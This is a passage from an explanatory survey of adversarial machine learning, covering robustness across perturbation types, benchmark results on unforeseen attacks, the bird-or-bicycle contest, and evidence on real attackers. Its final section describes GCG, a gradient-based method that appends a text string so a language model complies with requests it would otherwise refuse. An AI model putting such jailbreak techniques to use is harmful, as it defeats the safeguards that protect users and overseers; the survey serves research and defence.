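Suppose an image has a strong pixel typical of +1 and weak pixels typical of −1. It could be a +1 image after an L∞ attack or a −1 image after an L1 attack. The classifier must respond the same way in both cases, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, which is no better on average than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh note that real data are far more complicated, and their CIFAR-10 results show a much milder conflict.

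Rotations and shifts caused a larger drop. An attacker who could use either L∞ noise or a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels reduced the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 8.7%. Training on both kinds of change raised accuracy to 65.7%. But it fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation and shift with weaker noise, so training on each kind of change doesn't fully protect against mixtures of them.

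### Attacks that the defender did not expect

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using six attacks the networks had not seen in training. The attacks were L1 noise, elastic warping, changes to JPEG compression values, and artificial fog, snow and textured noise, all optimised to cause errors.

The score for each attack is the network's total accuracy over six attack strengths, divided by the total for networks trained against that attack and multiplied by 100. A network that scores 100 does as well as those trained against the attack. The table gives ε in brightness levels.

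| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training at four levels, the standard budget for ImageNet, tripled the average score on unexpected attacks. This is fairly good evidence that robustness inside the ball can help against attacks outside it. But beyond eight levels, that average fell while the L∞ score mostly kept rising, so someone choosing a network by L∞ score alone would have picked one that did worse on average against unexpected attacks.

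L2 training transferred better, with a best average of 50.7. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training image and uses no adversarial examples, raised one ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its clean accuracy.

Training against elastic warping has the same problem as L∞ training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that training against strong elastic warping improved accuracy on strong warping but reduced it on every other type of attack.

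More recent results are mixed. Wang and colleagues' L∞-trained ImageNet network also beat its predecessors under L1 and L2 attacks. But a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, as summarised in Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing, even where average robustness had improved. That result depends heavily on how strong the strongest attacks were, since milder ones don't affect it.

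### A contest with unrestricted images

The bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018 does not limit attackers to an epsilon ball. A defender's program labels each picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers see the program's code and weights, and they win if every human judge agrees on what their picture shows and the program confidently gives the other label.

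Under the proposal, a single confident mistake breaks a defence. The defence may abstain on any number of adversarial images, but it must label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, all correctly. Half the prize money is reserved for the first defence to survive 90 days of attacks. Every new defence must also withstand all the adversarial pictures that earlier attackers submitted.

These rules answer most of Gilmer and colleagues' objections. Attackers choose their own images, nobody has to measure similarity, and the test set attack counts as legitimate. However, people have to inspect the submissions, so measuring robust accuracy this way takes more work than running AutoAttack. If a model survived for 90 days, that would also show only that the participants had failed to find a mistake.

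Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two based on pixel changes and one on rotations and shifts. The open contest would begin only after defences had conclusively beaten all three. Tramèr and Boneh's results the following year suggest that even this first stage was demanding, although they used CIFAR-10, which is harder than the contest's task of telling birds from bicycles, and their networks could not abstain. The larger prize never became a standard measure of progress, and most papers continued to report robust accuracy at a fixed ε.

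### What real attackers do

Evidence about actual attacks mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and academia, summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real-world adversarial attack.

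*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this finding for intrusion detectors, which look for hostile activity in network traffic. Outsiders can't see a detector's gradients and usually can't query it. The features it measures also depend on each other, so an attacker can't change them independently, as they could with pixels. The paper describes simple changes, made without knowledge of the model, as the most practical attacks.

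*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mainly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) adds that attackers can target a deployed vision system without using adversarial examples.

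This evidence is incomplete, because successful evasions may go undetected and companies have little reason to publicise the ones they discover. Intrusion detection is also an unusually difficult setting for gradient attacks. Image filters that accept uploads and use public networks are easier targets, and attackers could use transfer attacks against them. So it is reasonable to conclude that gradient attacks are rare in practice, but not that they never happen or will stay rare.

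### From image classifiers to language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress was slow even on the toy problem of small perturbations. They consider attacks on large language models less clearly defined, harder to prevent and harder to evaluate, and warn that another decade of research may bring little meaningful progress.

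Research on the toy problem was not a complete failure, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose considerably. But the main method, adversarial training, depends on a precise set of permitted changes and a fast way to check whether an attack succeeded. The correct label for an image in the ball is known in advance, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and an attacker can rephrase a request in countless ways.

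The attacks have carried over to language models more readily than the defences. Talluri describes GCG, a method by Zou and colleagues for choosing a string of text to add to a request. Adding the string can make a language model comply when it would otherwise refuse. Like FGSM, GCG uses gradients with respect to the input, and its attacks often transfer to other models. But the added text can be obvious gibberish, so the attacker doesn't need to keep the change within a small ε.
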